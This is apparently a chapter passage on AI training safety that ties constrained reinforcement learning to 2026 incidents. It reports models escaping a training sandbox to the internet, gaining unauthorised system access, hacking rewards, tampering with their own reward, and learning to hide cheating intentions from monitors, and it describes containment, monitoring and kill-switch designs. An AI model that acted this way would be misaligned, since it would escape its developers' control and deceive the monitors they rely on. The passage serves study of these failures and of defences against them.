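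The July incident happened during an evaluation. On September 20, a model got out of the closed environment in which OpenAI was training it and reached the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI paused frontier training and resumed it on October 1, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

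Eighteen minutes is a fast response by most security teams' standards, but an agent that issues a command every ten seconds would issue 108 in that time. Monitoring of this kind limits how long a violation lasts but doesn't prevent it.

### Anthropic's paused environments

For several weeks, Anthropic also paused the higher-risk training environments for its unreleased models. An environment is a task together with its tools and grader. Anthropic described the pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on August 31 after the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the post, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review or a better monitor.

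According to the post, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking in a training run in February and went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier. In April, it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

Policy search makes it easy to return to a checkpoint, because θ holds everything the policy has learned. Doing so undoes the learning since that checkpoint, but not any effect the model has had on outside systems.

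Anthropic suspects that faulty environments contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment concentrated the faults far more than an ordinary training run would, so it shows that reward hacking can cause such behaviour, but not how much it contributed to the summer's incidents. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment this severe, and that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

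A milder version of this problem occurred in robotics, where policy search exploited negative masses in learned models of robots. A language model's training environment is also a simulation, and policy updates reinforce behavior that earns reward by exploiting the environment's faults.

### The environment as the limit

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a **safety case**, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that the same rigour is difficult for AI.

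The guidelines cover training only, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups them into three kinds of safeguard:

- **Alignment training** removes faulty tasks and adjusts graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment.
- **Containment** isolates the model's tools and repeatedly tests that isolation with models from the training run itself.
- **Monitoring** looks for misaligned actions as they happen, alerts a person on call and can pause a run automatically.

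Containment limits the effects of a model's actions without changing θ. In robotics terms, it imposes a state-wise constraint through the environment, somewhat like a shield. But a verified shield relies on a model of which actions are safe, and nobody has such a model for everything a capable agent might do with a computer. OpenAI instead has its strongest models search for weaknesses in the containment. It said in its October statement that the models had found no route to the internet that they could easily use without its monitors detecting it, but had found other weaknesses, which OpenAI used to strengthen its defences.

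OpenAI now trains its frontier models on a stored copy of part of the web, without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) says that training depends more heavily on isolation and monitoring because alignment is less certain at that stage. SafeOpt and its successors assume a safe starting policy, but OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training.

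The company has also made it faster to stop research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes a central service that authorises each research job to use a model. Once a job is ordered to stop, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If the service fails, it denies all requests. Research jobs that involve agents must also have an approved safety case.

Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose first assessments will cover models during training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to undermine their developers' safeguards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

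### Would a cost limit help?

As of November 2026, no laboratory appears to have reported a frontier training run with real tools that used a CMDP-style limit, with a measured expected cost and a learned multiplier. Laboratories may or may not be doing this privately.

The closest published practice is OpenAI's tracking of misalignment flags from one training step to the next. *How we measure alignment* says these flags inform decisions to continue, modify or pause a run. People therefore do part of what the multiplier does in a primal-dual method, but they can react to a single serious flag instead of an average.

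An average limit would suit frequent, minor faults, such as deleting a temporary file without permission, but would work poorly for rare breaches. As with the robot arm's rare contacts, most batches of episodes would contain no breach, so the learner would usually measure a cost of zero and lower the multiplier.

Putting the monitor's output into the objective carries a further risk, because the policy can lower its penalty either by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses, and policy search reinforces both. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that penalising a model when its written reasoning stated an intention to cheat could teach it to hide the intention and keep cheating.

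Both companies take precautions against this. Anthropic modified the monitor in its training environments to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it, and OpenAI's guidelines keep the model's written reasoning hidden from automated graders. In Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor experiments, by contrast, a penalty for unsafe proposals improved learning. Their safety check had a correct model of the quadrotor, so the learner could avoid the penalty only by proposing safe actions.
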